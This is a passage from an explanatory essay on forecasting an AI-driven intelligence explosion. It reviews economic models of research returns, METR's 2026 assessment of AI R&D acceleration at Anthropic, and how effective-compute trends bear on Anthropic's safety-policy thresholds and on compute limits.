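If research effort grows 2.4 times a year, an m of 2 gives an r of 0.8 and an m of 50 gives 4.5. Ho's range for software progress therefore includes both outcomes. Published central estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

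Some of these estimates assume that software improves 3x a year. Replacing that with Ho's estimate of 10x would slightly more than double r. Ho nevertheless considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, because the models do not treat growth in training compute as a source of software progress. If much of the past gain came from scaling up, the models overstate researchers' contribution. He gives about a 15% chance that software could advance 5 orders of magnitude in a year after automation, whereas Greenblatt's median is 6 orders of magnitude.

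*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method to calculate a threshold. Its calibration implies that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It also reports evidence that the gain has been rising.

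### Tadepalli's two conditions

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single r is not enough. In the Jones model, enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

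Neither kind of progress can sustain acceleration by itself. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

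Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, which Tadepalli measures by the number of staff. METR's time horizon grows at a rate g_h, and s is the share of that growth due to software. The constant k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At the baseline value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

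All the growth rates are in natural logarithms, so a g_ν of 0.92 means that efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or 2.5, each year. Tadepalli gets this figure from a weighted average of four earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Yearly multiplier | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices of open-weight models, after adjusting for hardware | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute needed for a fixed loss | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
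| Compute needed for fixed accuracy in image recognition | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1/6 |

Prices get the most weight because the model depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run, not how efficiently they can be trained. With staff growing by 0.86 a year, efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely above the threshold. Capability returns are much higher, at 3.45.

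Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence, 200,000 times:

| | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to support such an estimate. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

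The efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from interactions among the inputs. When efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, none of the draws produce an explosion, compared with 85% when it is in the fastest fifth.

The baseline of 1.07 also depends on choices that the random draws do not vary. Giving the four estimates equal weight lowers efficiency returns to 0.92. Leaving out the last estimate, which is far below the others, raises them to 1.26. The measure of research effort matters even more. If the denominator includes the compute used for experiments, it grows by about 1.15 a year and the returns fall to 0.80. If it counts only research and engineering staff across the sector, who increase by about 23% a year, the returns are 4.4.

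Some of the inputs also cover different periods. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data start in late 2022. The model omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also treats an AI with better research judgment than any person as merely more efficient, so it leaves out the superhuman judgment that is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

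### Whether past rates still hold

All these calculations use past rates, and there is now evidence that progress at one leading developer has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI.

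METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence it could publish is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
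|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

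Readers cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that this information could help other developers progress faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

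Still, some observers had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In the middle row of the four-year example, effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, for a total of 6 OOMs. Doubling that pace raises the total to 12 OOMs, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the original pace gives totals from 6.6 to 17.4 OOMs. These totals assume that a point of AECI always represents the same number of OOMs and that the new pace lasts for four years, and one year of data cannot confirm either assumption.

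METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. If so, software progress must have more than doubled, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. If compute contributed c OOMs a year and software s, then doubling the total with c unchanged requires software to contribute 2(c + s) − c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. That factor is 3 if compute and software contributed equally before, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute.

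Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Developing new methods requires both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor must grow by the square of the speedup in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts that speedup at 2 to 3 times, so labor must have grown 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

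The argument assumes that Anthropic did not also expand its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, speeding up software progress 2.5 times requires 5.3 times as much labor if experimental compute stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if compute grows by the same factor as labor.

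Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. AI's smaller share makes the compounding less alarming, since part of the speedup came from hardware that Anthropic cannot keep expanding at will. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

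### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Its early versions used effective compute directly. Version 1.0, from 2023, required new evaluations whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept a fourfold trigger and defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

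A rate of 35 times a year is 1.5 OOMs, the same as in the middle row of the four-year example. The rates in the other rows would produce very different rules:

| Software progress, per year | Growth in effective compute, per year | Time until a fourfold trigger | Two years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.3 times | 9 months | 40 times |
| 10 times | 32 times | 5 months | 1,000 times |
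| 50 times | 158 times | 3 months | 25,000 times |

The version in force since July 2026 instead compares rates of progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This is an improvement because errors in converting capability into compute mostly cancel in a ratio of two rates. Anthropic still has to choose a measure and a baseline period.

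Those choices matter when the result is close to 2. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

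The AECI estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so no calculation of this kind can show whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report suggests that the company has already crossed it.

### Limits on training compute

Rules that limit training compute have a different problem, because governments have to keep lowering the limit as software improves. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for software progress. At 3 times a year, a limit has to fall by a factor of ten about every 25 months, and at 60 times, about every 7 months. The time before training could fit on unmonitored hardware also varies widely across this range. According to the paper, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips (GPUs). If chips stayed the same and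 training took as long as before, matching a model that once took 10,000 GPUs would take only one after 8.4 years at the lower rate and 2.2 years at the higher one. Faster chips would shorten both times.

The paper concludes that governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.
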